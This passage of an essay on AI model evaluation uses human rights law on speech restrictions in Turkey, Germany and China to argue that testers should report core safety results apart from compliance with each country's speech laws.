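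The Turkish order against Grok, which was based partly on insults to the president, shows how human rights law could be used to test a government's claim about local values. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him under its law against insulting the president, and that the law should change. The UN Human Rights Committee likewise says that insults shouldn't carry heavier penalties because of who the target is. The Turkish government can call respect for the president a local value, but it has already lost that argument in a court whose judgments bind it.

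Germany's ban on denying the Holocaust is a less clear case. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted a French conviction for the same offence in 1996, then advised in 2011 that countries shouldn't punish opinions about historical facts. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot in Germany should follow a stricter rule than one in the United States.

China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so its test for restricting speech doesn't bind a Chinese regulator who removes separatist content. Governments that did ratify it often ignore it. The covenant also permits restrictions for national security, so almost any government can at least begin to argue that its own are allowed.

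A more modest safeguard would be for testers to report a model's results on the common core as "safety" and its compliance with each country's speech laws under a separate heading. A Kenyan buyer could then see that a model had passed the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and that its developer had trained it to avoid discussing Taiwan. Governments could still censor, but other countries wouldn't have to accept the censorship as part of a safety certificate.
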